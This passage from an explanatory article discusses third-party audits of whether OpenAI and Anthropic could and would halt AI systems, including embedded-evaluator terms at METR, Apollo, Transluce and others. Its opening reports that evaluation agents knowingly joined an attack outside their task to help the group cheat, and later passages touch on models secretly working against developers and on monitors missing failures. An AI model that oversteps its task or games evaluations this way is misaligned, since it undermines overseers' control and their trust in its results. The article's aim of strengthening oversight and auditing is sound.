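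About 95% of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. Their recorded reasoning showed that they recognised the attack was outside their task but joined in because they thought it would help the group find ways to cheat.

Wijk and colleagues could establish much less about how OpenAI responded. The seven questions they had agreed on with the company were all about the agents and their tasks. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs were out of scope. OpenAI also set the period under investigation, which ended on 13 July. OpenAI began stopping the evaluation on 19 July, so the investigators could not assess the halt.

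They also found an interruption they could not explain. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, including every main coordinator of the attack that the investigators had identified. The cause could have been a time limit, a fault or somebody's decision. Which it was would be one of the most important facts to settle in an audit of OpenAI's ability to stop.

An auditor should also decide from the start how evidence is selected, since a company could otherwise leave out awkward cases, even by accident. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI, to its credit, invited them back and provided 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators then substantially revised their report.

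The investigators had far too much material to read in six days, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. The agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, later wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident", as quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). An audit of whether a company could and would halt a system would rely less on AI agents, because the records of who ordered a halt and when are much shorter than the transcripts of a thousand agents.

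Any auditor who needs a company's invitation has some reason to be tactful. The investigators also acknowledged that a report that embarrassed OpenAI might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They said this affected some of their judgements about drafting and redactions, but they stood by their conclusions.

### What auditors may examine at Anthropic

Anthropic's policy provides for a third party to review, about once a year, whether the company followed its main procedural commitments. The policy limits the review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer could confirm that Risk Reports appeared on time and that the right executives approved them without judging whether those executives made good decisions. Because the policy does not require Anthropic to withdraw a dangerous model, the company could pass the review even if its means of withdrawing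 one did not work.

METR's newer role at Anthropic is much broader. Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six people received offices, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

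METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic may require redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture details. METR may describe the redactions and object to them publicly. The exception for privileged information could matter more than it seems, because lawyers are likely to be involved in any decision to withdraw a major product.

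These terms suit an investigation of whether Anthropic would be willing to stop very well. METR could ask to see past alerts and overruled recommendations, and could talk to duty staff informally. Anthropic seems to have this kind of work in mind, since its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators can verify whether a company is keeping its safety commitments. A timed drill would need more than access to tools and documents, because Anthropic would also have to let METR interrupt a service.

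Other evaluators have less freedom. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, for example, carries out narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic also reserves the right to approve reports from firms it has not worked with, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. People familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that on 5 October, ten days before METR's terms became public, both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication.

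### What auditors may examine at OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a defined subject:

| Assessor | Subject | What it could reveal about stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether monitoring would detect it | Whether OpenAI would notice a reason to halt |
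| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a possible later study of monitoring | Failures that existing monitors missed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour | Whether test results are good enough to act on |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Little directly, since the work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

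All of this could help OpenAI notice danger, but none of it tests whether the company could withdraw a model or would choose to. Zvi Mowshowitz complains more broadly in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. A follow-up by Transluce in early 2027 may come closer, because OpenAI intends to share information on how test results affect its release decisions.

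The access is also narrower than the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says the assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards for this kind of work exist yet.

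These limits would make it much harder to study whether a company would be willing to stop. An engineer whose warning was overruled may not be on the approved list, and may not want to talk if the company would know. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers closely involved in METR's investigation, ostensibly for sharing information improperly with outside collaborators. Even if the dismissals were justified, they could make other staff more cautious.

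Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

Transluce's terms have a similar mixture of limits and protections. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its six-week study will include at least one model used only inside OpenAI, but it is not allowed to publish results about such models. Outsiders would therefore learn nothing from the study about a dangerous model in internal use. However, Transluce will publish which requests for access OpenAI refused, and will send its complete findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can review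 the chief executive's decisions.

Most of these restrictions exist to protect trade secrets, which an audit of whether a company could and would stop a system would hardly need to reveal. The public could learn that a drill took 74 minutes, that 12 copies kept running and that executives overruled one recommendation in six without learning anything about how Kestrel works. The company would have good reason to withhold some details, such as how to trigger or block the switch, but no good reason to withhold the results.

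Such an audit would also have to be repeated, because staff leave and software changes between drills. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) offers a suitable model for the timing. METR assessed whole companies rather than single models, and designed the assessments to recur at intervals instead of waiting for a launch.
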